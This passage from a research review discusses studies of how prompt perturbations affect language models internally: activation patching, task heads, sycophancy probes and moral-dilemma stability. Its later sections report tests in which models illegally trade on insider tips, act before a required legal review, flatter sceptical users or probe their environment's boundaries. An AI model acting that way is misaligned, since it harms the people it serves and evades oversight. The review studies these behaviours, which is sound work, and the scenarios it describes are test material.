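In the two models that passed, patching tended to work best in the layers with the least divergence. The p-values for both correlations are below 0.001, but neighbouring layers have similar values, so each model's 32 layers amount to only about three to five independent observations. With five, a correlation must be at least 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and with fewer it must be larger. The results are reasonable evidence that the two maps don't coincide in these models, but weak evidence that they are generally opposites.

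Patching should also favour early layers wherever the weakness lies, because copying the original state into the first layer is close to giving the model the original prompt, which should restore most answers. A late patch leaves noisy information in all the earlier layers, which the model can use again as it writes each token of a long solution. In Llama-3, divergence grows with depth, so it would correlate negatively with any measurement that falls with depth.

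Phi-3.5 is more puzzling. Its divergence starts high and is 34–60% lower by the last layer, and its patching recovery is highest at layers 1–8. Two measurements that both start high would normally correlate positively. The correlation of −0.88 is possible only if divergence drops steeply right after the first layer or so and then slowly rises again.

Patching doesn't always point to early layers, either. In Qwen2.5-14B, which passed the 80% test, patching worked best at layer 23 of 48. But patching in random noise also restored 20.5% of the model's answers, so some of the recovery didn't depend on the original states. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) had earlier found that the location identified by patching can depend heavily on how researchers corrupt the prompt and score the result.

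A fourth measurement pointed to late layers. Labiosa and colleagues compared divergence on problems the model got wrong because of the noise with divergence on problems it still got right. In Phi-3.5, divergence was almost the same in both groups up to layer 14 for most kinds of noise. The groups separated at layers 20–27 and differed most at layers 28–32, by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most kinds of noise and 0.9 for homophones.

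These findings are compatible. Noise enters in the early layers, where a patch can remove it, and grows into an error only on some problems. The error becomes visible in the late layers. This account doesn't require any single layer to be weak. The shape of the divergence curve was nearly the same on three tests (correlations above 0.95 in Phi-3.5 and Mistral), so it mostly reflects the model and is of little use for identifying which answers are at risk.

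### Where does an adapter help?

The third map is hard to interpret because the adapters rarely helped. The table gives the change in accuracy on noisy problems, in percentage points, compared with the same model without an adapter. It leaves out Mistral, whose learning rate was unsuitable, and Gemma, on which adapters had almost no effect.

| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
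|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (8–11 in Qwen) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (20–23 in Qwen) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (24–27 in Qwen) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Adapters in every layer also lowered accuracy on problems without noise, by 8 to 14 points, which suggests that the training damaged the models' reasoning. The adapter results may therefore show where training does the least harm rather than where noise does its damage.

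Labiosa and colleagues attribute the pattern to "cascade disruption", in which an adapter changes the input to every later layer, so an early adapter disturbs more of the network. Their measurements on clean problems support part of this explanation. Hidden states changed only above the adapter, and the total change was largest for the earliest adapters. However, accuracy fell most with adapters in the lower-middle layers, not the earliest. In four models, the correlation between the total change in hidden states and the change in accuracy was between −0.43 and −0.66. With only six adapter positions per model, none of these correlations is significant.

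The paper also claims that the layers identified by the other methods were the worst places for an adapter, but this is too strong for patching in Phi-3.5. Patching worked best at layers 1–8, and adapters at layers 0–4 and 5–9 lowered performance by only 1.4 and 0.9 points, compared with 5.3 at layers 10–14. In Qwen, two measurements of the weights and gradients predicted that layers 8–11 would be the best place for an adapter, but those layers were the worst. The safer conclusion is that none of the methods found a good place for a repair.

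On MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, only one position across two models had a clear effect, a loss of 1.8 points at layers 10–14 of Phi-3.5. The harm on GSM8K may therefore build up as the model writes a long solution.

In an earlier version of the experiment, an adapter at layers 15–19 of Phi-3.5 seemed to raise accuracy on noisy problems by 7.3 points. Its training included an added stability loss, which penalised the adapter for moving hidden states away from those of the original model. But the test stopped every solution after 100 tokens, often before the model had reached its answer, and scored unfinished solutions as empty, so an adapter could score better by making solutions shorter. When Labiosa and colleagues raised the limit to 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. A Qwen adapter trained without the stability loss went from raising accuracy by 11.6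 points to lowering it by 7.5.

Locating a behaviour may not show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) pointed out that a successful edit at a suggested location doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best choice. In *Behemoth* (2026), which used fully synthetic data, activation patching correctly indicated the best layer for one method of editing facts, but not that ordinary fine-tuning worked best in the last layers. The best place for a repair therefore depends on the kind of repair as well as on where the failure arises.

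### A model can diverge more and fail less

Comparing Llama-3-8B with Phi-3.5 gives direct evidence against using divergence to rank models. Labiosa and colleagues tested both on three further kinds of noise (inserted characters, swapped characters and neighbouring-key typos), using 200 problems that each model had solved without noise.

| | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence at the last layer | 0.016–0.023 | 0.066–0.105 |
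| The same, as an angle | 10–12° | 21–27° |
| Correct answers that survived the noise | 60–72% | 87–90% |

Llama-3's divergence was more than four times as large as the other model's, yet it lost far fewer of its correct answers. Using divergence to rank the two models by fragility would have put them in the wrong order.

The comparison covers only two models, each tested on problems it could already solve. Llama-3 solves fewer problems than Phi-3.5 (78.4% against 85.4%), so its set may have been slightly easier, although this is unlikely to explain a gap of around 20 points. The angles may also be on different scales. If Phi-3.5's hidden states for unrelated problems were only 15° apart, a 12° shift would be large, but it would be small in a model whose states were typically 60° apart. Dividing each model's divergence by its typical distance between unrelated problems might change which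 model diverges more, but raw divergence still can't serve as a fragility score across models.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the ratio of divergence in the last third of the layers to divergence in the first third rose with model size, from 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion. This alone does not show that larger models are more fragile towards the output, because the ratio also rises if early divergence falls. Without a matching rise in errors, there is no reason to treat the higher ratio as a defect.

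### Which perturbation does the most damage?

Measurements can also disagree about the perturbations themselves. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six changes to 300 Wikipedia passages and tested four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters). Some of the changes, such as replacing tokens at random, destroy meaning, so they are not prompt perturbations in the strict sense. Because the passages have no correct answer, the researchers measured how much of the generated text changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average negative log-likelihood (the logarithm of perplexity).

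The table shows the results for the smallest GPT-2 with 30% of the text changed. The negative log-likelihood was 3.92 without any change.

| Perturbation | Change in generated text | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

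Random characters changed the generated text most, while random tokens made the text most unpredictable. Across the six perturbations, the rankings by these two measures have a Spearman correlation of 0.49. The measures agree closely when 5% of the text is changed (0.89), but much less when 50% is changed (0.14).

Chan and colleagues then measured the hidden states in two ways. Representation similarity compares the pattern of similarities among a passage's tokens before and after the change. It was lowest for random characters and typos and stayed fairly high for shuffling. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent directions the hidden states vary in. For each token, the researchers divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest, and used

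intrinsic dimension = 1 / average of ln(second distance / nearest distance)

An average logarithm of 0.1 gives an estimated intrinsic dimension of 10. At the higher rates of change, random characters and typos lowered the intrinsic dimension in early layers, while random tokens raised it most. A perturbation can have a large effect on one of these measures and a small or opposite effect on another.

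Tokenization makes part of this comparison unreliable. Chan and colleagues cut all passages to 128 tokens so that the sets of hidden states had the same size. But a typo can split one token into three, and the hidden state at position 50 may then belong to a different word than in the original passage. Low similarity for typos may reflect misaligned words as well as altered processing. Only the random-token and shuffling perturbations keep the number of tokens the same. Tokenization may also explain why the negative log-likelihood for random characters fell from 7.21 to 6.73 when the share of changed characters rose from 30% to 50%. Very garbled text breaks into short fragments, which may each be easier to predict than a whole word.

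The study also compared GPT-2's 144 attention heads. As in the comparison of layers, the ones that changed most were not the ones where a patch helped most. Induction heads attend to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. Under random tokens and shuffling, heads that scored higher on this behaviour tended to spread their attention more widely than before (correlations of 0.57 and 0.61), but restoring their original output did not repair the model's predictions more than restoring other heads did (−0.15 and −0.02). Restoration helped most for copying heads, which make the tokens they attend to more likely in the output. Copying correlated with recovery at 0.74 and 0.60, but with the change in attention at only 0.13 and 0.25. These are correlations in one small model from 2019, and copying heads may simply have more influence on the output than others.

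All the measures agreed in a more controlled comparison. Chan and colleagues used the model's gradients to choose harmful replacement tokens and compared them with random replacements at the same positions. In GPT-2, the chosen tokens changed the generated text more, raised the negative log-likelihood from 8.52 to 11.03, lowered representation similarity and raised intrinsic dimension more. Internal and external measures are therefore more likely to agree when the comparison keeps the model, the type of change and its position the same.

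Comparisons between model families showed less agreement. Random tokens changed the intrinsic dimension more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, but raised the GPT-2 models' negative log-likelihood less. The families use different tokenizers, so this comparison is approximate.

### Localised, distributed and entangled failures

Researchers can also use patching to classify models by how concentrated their failures are. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the format of numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the altered version.

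| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, number formats | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| First divergence, flipped answers (average layer) | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| First divergence, other answers (average layer) | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Failures restored by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
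| Best repair rate | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

The flip rates for number formats are surprisingly high. They appear to be percentages of all pairs, so Mistral must have solved at least 63% of the original problems in that group. Labiosa and colleagues found that a newer version of Mistral-7B solved only 59.6% of GSM8K problems. Different prompts or an easier selection of problems could explain the difference, but errors in extracting the answers might also have inflated the flip rates.

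Han and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded the first layer at which the original and altered problems gave different top tokens. In all three models, this happened about two layers earlier when the answer flipped. The difference is statistically significant but predicts flips only weakly, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.61.

They also measured how often the gap between the two predictions grows from one layer to the next, and called this the Cascading Amplification Index. If the gap first appears at layer 20 and grows in 6 of the next 10 steps, the index is 0.6. In Mistral, the index averaged 0.616 for flipped answers and 0.545 for stable ones, and the differences were smaller in the other models. Its AUCs were 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen. The margin alone reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.96 in the study by Hu and colleagues, which used other models and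 questions.

Among the three models, those whose divergence began later had fewer flips. This order would be expected if internal fragility caused brittleness, but three models would fall into it by chance one time in six. The comparison of Llama-3 with Phi-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, although it measured the amount of divergence rather than where divergence began.

Based on the patching results, Han and colleagues call Llama's failures localised, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled. The distributed and entangled labels differ in whether removing a layer's attention output or its feed-forward output repaired more answers. Since each type is represented by only one model, the study can't separate the type of failure from the other differences between the models.

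The low patching figures may also reflect the method. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" reorders the tokens, so a state copied to the same position may belong to a different word. Among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models that Labiosa and colleagues tested from these three families, only Llama-3 passed their 80% test. *Fragile Reasoning* has no comparable check. Removing one component in a single layer repaired 29 of Qwen's 60 failures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these failures have no identifiable location. But removing a component is a crude change, and when a model is close to switching answers, many other changes could also restore the correct one.

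Even a truly low recovery rate may not indicate fragility. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) patched function vectors, which are internal summaries of a task, between runs with different prompt templates. Average recovery was 28–30% in Llama models and 10% in an instruction-tuned Gemma model, although Gemma performed the tasks more accurately when steered with its own vectors. The study attributes Gemma's low recovery to the effect being spread over many layers, so that no single layer restores it. A mechanism spread out in this way could just as well be sturdier than a concentrated one.

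Han and colleagues tested their classification by trying to repair the failures. They fine-tuned a few selected layers, or added the average difference between the original and altered hidden states to steer the model back. The best method left roughly nine in ten failures unrepaired in every model, fixing 27 of 222 in Llama, 14 of 195 in Qwen and 16 of 305 in Mistral. Llama's repair rate is significantly higher than Mistral's, but its difference from Qwen's is not statistically significant (p is about 0.08).

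Fine-tuning layers 3–5 repaired 11.3% of Llama's failures, but the adapters that Labiosa and colleagues placed in its early layers lowered accuracy. One reason may be that the repair rate covers only problems whose answers had flipped, while the adapter scores cover all the noisy problems. A repair that fixes one failure in nine can still lower overall accuracy if it breaks enough correct answers.

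### Task heads that activate too weakly

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether the mechanism for a task still works when the model fails at it, rather than where the failure happens. They presented each of 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, either as an instruction ("The capital city of Japan is") or as examples ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy at finding antonyms varied fourfold depending on the prompt.

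Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head. In capital-city prompts, some heads produced words such as "cities", which describe the task rather than the answer. They call these lexical task heads. A head counts as one if, in at least 10% of prompts, at least one of its ten highest-scoring words is on a list for the task. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompts used instructions or examples.

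To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts for the same task and copied the averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task. Averages from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect, so the heads carry task-specific information. Other heads, called retrieval heads, then find the answer. When the researchers amplified the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer.

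Prompts that led to wrong answers tended to activate fewer lexical task heads, and to activate them less strongly. Sometimes another task competed with the intended one. Yang and colleagues gave the model the examples "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea" and asked it to complete "Bluesmobile:", a car from a film. The intended answer was the maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so that example fits both "product and maker" and "product and country". In such ambiguous prompts, the heads for the country task were more active than usual.

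Amplifying the average output of the correct task's heads repaired some of the failures, which is the study's best evidence that the model still had the knowledge it needed. The average contained the task but not the answer, so the model must have retrieved the answer itself. Most of the other studies patched in the original state of the same question, which can't show this because that state may already contain the answer.

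The evidence has limits. Switching between instructions and examples changes more than a typo or a paraphrase does, because examples also show the expected form of the answer. The tasks all have simple names, and the logit lens would miss heads that represent a task in a form it can't turn into words. The effects also vary widely, so for some tasks most of the mechanism must lie outside these heads.

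### Features that respond to the added word

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trace failures to competition between two kinds of internal features. They added one word to the end of each of 900 questions, either polite, random (such as "banana") or insulting to varying degrees. In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, they mapped how much each feature contributed to the answer using transcoders, which translate a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret.

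They defined core features as the quarter whose activation varied least across the perturbations and variant features as the quarter whose activation varied most. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, adding a word raised the activation of variant features by 108–163% and lowered that of core features by 32–42%. They suggest that the added word redirects computation away from stable reasoning.

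This partly follows from the definition, because features chosen for varying a lot under perturbation will show large changes under the same perturbations. The most active features often responded to the added word itself, such as "please" or "banana". Even a completely robust model would presumably have features that respond to the word "banana" in the prompt.

Each feature's influence on the answer is a fairer test, because it wasn't used to select the features. Across the three datasets, the influence of core features changed by an average of 40%, compared with 45% for randomly chosen features and 49% for variant ones. On MMLU, it changed less for variant features than for core ones. The case for two distinct circuits is therefore weak.

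The flips may also come largely from the test format. When seven models had to answer in a single token, an added word significantly lowered accuracy in 24 of 35 comparisons, but in only 4 of 35 when they could answer freely. With a swear word added, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 82% to 50% on GSM8K in the one-token test, while its average accuracy over all three datasets fell only from 79.4% to 77.5% with free answers. If most of the errors disappear when the model can answer freely, they are poor evidence that the added word damaged its reasoning.

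### Is weak activation a kind of fragility?

If internal fragility means how easily internal states stop supporting correct behaviour, a task head that activates too weakly counts as fragile. The change in prompt weakened the task signal, so the hidden states no longer led to the right answer. The mechanism would have worked with another prompt, but that makes little difference to someone relying on the model.

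But people who infer weak representations from brittle answers usually mean that the model has learned the fact or the task poorly. In the Bluesmobile example, the task signal was weak on one prompt, while the link between the car and its maker may have been sound. Calling the whole representation fragile would confuse performance on one prompt with competence. If tests can show that the model has the knowledge, the failure is better described as fragile access to sound knowledge.

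A successful repair is not enough to show that weak activation caused a failure, because a strong enough intervention can override what the prompt asks for. When Yang and colleagues amplified the heads for Python, a model that had been writing JavaScript switched to Python 90% of the time, and with still more amplification it only repeated the word "Python". The switch doesn't show that the original prompt had activated Python too weakly. If raising the heads to their usual level in successful prompts repairs a failure, weak activation probably caused it, but a repair that needs several times that level may be forcing the answer.

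Adding examples to the prompt avoids this problem, since it doesn't interfere with the model's internals. In 14 of the 17 tasks, prompts with more examples had higher accuracy and more or stronger activity in the lexical task heads. The weights were the same throughout, so a lack of learned knowledge can't explain the errors that the extra examples corrected. But the examples may also have helped in other ways, such as by showing the expected format, so we can't tell from the correlation how much of the improvement came from these heads.

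## Can a model give steady answers and still be fragile?

A program that answers A to every multiple-choice question has a prompt sensitivity of zero. Typos, paraphrases and pages of random letters never change its answer, but neither does a different question. A low count of flips is therefore evidence of sound internals only if the model changes its answer when the correct answer changes.

A model's answers should stay the same after harmless edits to a prompt and change after edits that alter the correct answer. Prompt perturbations measure only how often answers change after harmless edits, and average accuracy can hide even those changes. Suppose one model changes its answer after 2% of harmless edits and 20% of meaningful ones, while another does so after 6% and 90%. The first model has the better brittleness score, but the second responds much more reliably to changes in the question.

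### Edits that should change the answer

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked at both rates using 50 programming problems from the website LeetCode. They edited each problem up to ten times in a row, in one of three ways:

- Deletion removes about a tenth of the words at each step.
- A lexical flip swaps a word that determines the task, such as "max" for "min".
- Jargon inflation replaces an ordinary word with an obscure technical one, such as "characters" with "graphemes".

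They then ran the models' code on the tests for the original problem. After a flip or a jargon edit, they treated a pass as a sign that the model had ignored the edit and a failure as a sign that it had adapted.

| Edit | Passed the original tests | Passed with the function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Lexical flip | 46% | 34% |
| Jargon inflation | 56% | 46% |

The first column comes from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed about as often under deletion as on the unedited problems but adapted to only 54% of the flips and 44% of the jargon edits. The function name explains part of this, because a name such as "countSegments" can convey the task after most of the description is gone and may also lead the model to a memorised solution. The models passed the original tests less often under all three edits when the name was hidden.

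The adaptation figures are rough, because failing the old tests doesn't show that the code solves the new problem. The models failed 8–15% of the unedited problems, and such failures would count as adaptation too. A correct solution could also be counted as a failure to adapt, because the old tests may still be correct for an edited problem. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flips and the jargon edits, and nobody recomputed the correct outputs. In one problem, the models had to count the segments of "non-space characters" in a text. When "characters" became "phonemes" or "morphemes", they still split the text at the spaces, as a sensible human programmer might.

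Models that reason before answering were no better. Ismailov and Asanova tested them only with the function name hidden. The reasoning models passed the original tests 4 points more often than the other models under jargon inflation, and the difference under lexical flips was not significant. Their written reasoning often changed a lot while their code still solved the old problem, so a changed explanation is poor evidence that a model has taken an edit into account.

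*Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) avoids the main weakness of this test by using a logic solver to find the correct answer after each edit. Each edit changed a logical operator, such as "or" to "and", and a language model revised the sentence to match. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, none of the seven models' accuracy moved by more than 6 points when the correct answer stayed the same. When the correct answer changed, six of the seven lost at least 16 points. Gemma3-27B gained 3.6 points when the answer stayed the same and lost 23.3 when it changed, so a test that used only answer-preserving edits would have made it look robust.

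The models may have been repeating memorised answers, but the evidence for this is weak. After an answer-changing edit, Llama3-8B gave the old answer 42% of the time, Gemma3-27B 28% and Qwen3-4B 16%. FOLIO has three possible answers, so guessing would produce the old one a third of the time. The edited problems may also have been harder. Neither study examined hidden states, so a model that wrote the familiar code after "max" was changed to "min" may still have represented the new word correctly.

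### Resisting a sceptical user

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, did examine hidden states, and argues that a model can resist pressure merely because it fails to represent that pressure internally. The study asked three models questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution, along with a user comment that was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The question and the scientific consensus stayed the same as the comment changed. The study mainly measured how often a response used phrases that assert the consensus.

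| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in assertive phrases under strong scepticism (climate) | +0.119 | +0.054 | +0.002 |
| Accuracy of a probe for scepticism | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Change in assertiveness over five turns | −0.09 | −0.22 | +0.17 |

None of the models retreated from the consensus in a single exchange. Llama's rate of assertive phrases nearly tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, and a separate judge model rated its response to the sceptical user as more assertive in 64% of pairs. Mistral barely changed and was the steadiest of the three, judged by outputs alone.

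The probe had to tell strongly sceptical prompts from neutral ones using the hidden states. Because it worked perfectly on Qwen and much less well on Mistral, Cheon calls Qwen's robustness "active" and Mistral's "accidental". Qwen supposedly represents the scepticism but its answers stay steady anyway, while Mistral largely fails to represent it. If so, active robustness should last, and accidental robustness should fail when the conversation gets longer or the topic changes.

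The longer conversations don't fit this prediction well. Over five turns of growing scepticism, Qwen's assertiveness fell the most, while Mistral's rose. Mistral became responsive, as predicted, but it moved towards the consensus. Llama's average changed little because its assertiveness fell by 0.38 on statements of fact and rose by 0.50 on corrections of myths. Each condition had few items, so these figures are imprecise.

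The results for other topics don't separate the two labels either. On climate, user scepticism raised Llama's rate of assertive phrases by 0.112 for facts and 0.133 for myths. On vaccines, it raised the rate by only 0.049 for facts and lowered it by 0.050 for myths, so Llama corrected vaccine myths less firmly for sceptical users. Qwen's rate for facts rose by almost the same amount on vaccines (0.061) as on climate (0.065). The probe was perfect in both models, so it could not have predicted which one would weaken on a new topic.

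The probe itself also has problems. A perfect score shows that the two kinds of prompt produce different hidden states, which is unsurprising when one kind contains sceptical remarks and the other doesn't. The probe might be detecting particular words or the length of the prompt. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted with an AUC of 0.657 whether a model's code would be correct, so the researchers removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states before training their probe. Cheon reports no such control. A probe that distinguished sceptical users from concerned ones would be more informative, because both add a comment to the question. Testing the probe on new wordings would also help, since the near-perfect probes in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning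 on Incorrect Responses* did little better than guessing on paraphrased questions.

Mistral's 72% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so its hidden states contain some of the signal. A non-linear probe reached only 46%, which Cheon takes as a sign that no robust representation exists. But each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and the published confidence intervals correspond to about 50 examples per model, so few that a flexible classifier can easily fail. The information might also be at another token.

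*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified attention heads that carry the user's opinion in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The user in that study proposed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, which is a more specific signal than general doubt about climate science. Still, the finding makes it less likely that Mistral models simply do not detect the user's opinion.

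Activation patching was inconclusive. Copying Llama's hidden state from the neutral run into the sceptical run restored the neutral behaviour for half of the items, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), and Mistral was not tested this way. The "accidental" label is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about one model. The behavioural results are better evidence that steadiness in a single exchange on a single topic may not last.

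### Steadiness on familiar prompts

Tests of misbehaviour often reuse a published scenario, which models may have seen in training. In one such scenario, the model plays a trading agent at a struggling company, receives an illegal tip about a merger and must decide whether to trade on it. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, changed the scenario's names, formatting, tool names and wording, separately and together, while keeping the decision the same. They ran seven models 300 times on each variant.

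| Model | Gap between the lowest and highest violation rates |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.7 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 71.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.7 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.7 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B | 0 points |

The rate varied by only 3–10 points between batches of 300 runs of the same prompt, so sampling noise can't explain the large gaps. With different company names, Llama-3.3 traded illegally in 88% of trials (Phoenix Asset Management), 77% (WhiteStone Inc), 53% (Granite Capital) and 43% (Meridian Partners). The paper attributes Llama's lowest rate, 0%, to a change of company name, but that conflicts with these figures, so the 0% probably came from another kind of edit. Rewriting sentences had a larger effect than changing names or formatting.

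Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B never traded illegally in 27,000 trials. Libert and colleagues suggest that these models may reject insider trading however someone describes it, or may have learned to recognise and refuse this particular scenario. Every variant kept the scenario's structure, so the results fit either explanation.

In a follow-up, the same group wrote 200 variants of the scenario, 50 in each of four length classes, and ran each one 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 never traded illegally. Llama-3.3 did so in more than 85% of trials with the published prompt but about 1% with much shorter versions. Qwen3's rate was 0% with much shorter versions and around 30% with slightly shorter ones. A researcher who tested Llama only on the much shorter versions would have concluded that it was both safe and steady.

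The group suggests that publishing the scenario may have led later models to imitate the misconduct it describes. The usual worry is the opposite, that models learn to behave well on known tests. However, the study didn't examine the training data, and length could explain part of the pattern. Llama 2's violation rate also rose as prompts approached the published length, but the published prompt didn't stand out from others of similar length. Short versions may also leave out some of the pressure to break the law.

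To avoid the problem of familiarity, Libert and colleagues wrote three new dilemmas and gave them to nine models, most of them newer. In one, a monitoring agent must choose whether to stop a chemical leak before the legal review that its instructions require. In another, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The third concerns how openly a financial service's agent answers a question about data policies. Each dilemma had five paraphrases at each of five levels of severity, with 100 trials per combination. They scored stability as

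stability = 1 − √(average variance between paraphrases / 0.30)

The variance excludes the part expected from sampling noise, and 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates between 0 and 1 can have. Suppose a model chooses to act in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of trials under the five paraphrases, at every level of severity. The total variance is 0.05. Subtracting the 0.0025 expected from noise leaves 0.0475, so stability is 1 − √(0.0475/0.30), or about 0.60.

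At a single level of severity, paraphrasing changed the rate by up to 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. For eight of the nine models, the change exceeded 50 points on at least one dilemma. Steadiness also depended on the dilemma. On a score that combines stability with three other measures of coherence, Llama-3.3 got a perfect 1.00 for the chemical leak but 0.36 for the data policies.

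These results make zero violations weaker evidence of general robustness, but they don't show that the earlier refusals came only from recognition. The Claude and GPT models were newer versions, and the dilemmas had two defensible answers, whereas insider trading is plainly illegal. When extra information made one answer to the data-policy question clearly right, GPT-5.4 chose it essentially every time, although its choices in the ambiguous version were unstable. A model may therefore answer steadily in clear cases and still be easily swayed when the right answer is unclear.

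Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, also found that instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. Across four models and about 129,000 judgments, verdicts on 37.9% of the dilemmas were robust to surface noise but changed when the story's point of view changed. A model that passes one kind of perturbation test may therefore fail another, although a new point of view may legitimately alter how a reader sees the conflict.

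Steadiness can also depend on which behaviour researchers count. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents no fixed goal and reworded their instructions. The agents still spent most of their time exploring, but one model's attempts to probe the boundaries of its environment fell from about three turns per run to almost none. In an education scenario, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another, though each wording had only ten runs.

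A five-day project in 2026 applied 26 prompt variations to tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 14 models, to look for general patterns. The results were inconsistent. More capable models were not clearly steadier, and changes to tone or framing did not reliably have larger effects than typos or formatting. In the sycophancy test, almost all models' responses varied more when the prompt was reworded than when the same prompt was repeated. Presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, especially in weaker models.

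The project used only two or three base prompts per test, so it could easily have missed a pattern. Many of the original scores were also close to 0 or 1, where a model can seem steady because its score has little room to move further in that direction. Likewise, a violation rate of zero can't show whether a model was far from breaking the law or close to it.

### Consistent errors

The margin that keeps a correct answer stable can also keep a wrong one stable. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.95, a typo is unlikely to change its answer. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse long-term memories of a user, Gemini 3 Pro failed all 50 sampled sycophancy cases both before and after paraphrasing, so its prompt sensitivity on this measure was zero. GPT-5.2 failed 52% each time, but some of its individual results may have changed, because the comparison uses average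 rates.

Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, uses a simple model of a changing internal state to show how stability and error can coexist. Suppose a state z follows the rule

new z = 0.5 × old z − 1

and the answer is correct only if z ends up positive. Wherever z starts, it approaches −2, and any disturbance halves at each step. The system is very stable and always wrong. It is an illustration, and Okutomi does not present it as a description of how language models work.

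The study then tested whether confident errors come with unusually sensitive hidden states. GPT-4.1-mini answered 532 yes-or-no factual questions and rated its confidence. From these, Okutomi took 40 that it had answered correctly and 40 that it had answered incorrectly, all with a confidence of at least 0.8. The next step was to run the same questions through three open models, add small random changes to the input embeddings and calculate

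sensitivity = length of displacement / length of the added noise

| Model | Confidently correct | Confidently wrong | All questions, standard prompt | All questions, self-critical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.82 | 17.11 | 16.97 | 10.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.98 | 15.26 | 15.12 | 9.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.51 | 4.51 | 4.51 | 4.13 |

The confident errors showed no clear excess sensitivity. A smaller check with reworded questions gave a similar result in two of the models. This is weak evidence against treating every confident error as a sign of fragile internals. GPT-4.1-mini made the errors, and the open models may have answered many of the same questions correctly. The interval for the difference in Llama, −0.65 to 1.28, also includes a gap of about half a standard deviation. A better test would use each open model's own confident errors.

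Asking the models to check for missing evidence before answering lowered sensitivity by about 40% in the two Llama-based models and 8% in Qwen. Okutomi cautions that this doesn't make the answers more likely to be correct. It also may not show that the hidden states became more robust. If the noise covers every token, its total norm grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so doubling the prompt's length would lower the sensitivity score by about 29% even if the hidden state moved just as far.

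A self-critical prompt that also let GPT-4.1-mini decline to answer reduced confident errors from 21.1% of all questions to 6.4%. But the model then answered only 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was 67.4%, compared with 63.9% when it had to answer everything, so most of the benefit came from declining. On questions about literature, entertainment and technical standards, the prompt made the overall results worse, even with credit for declining.

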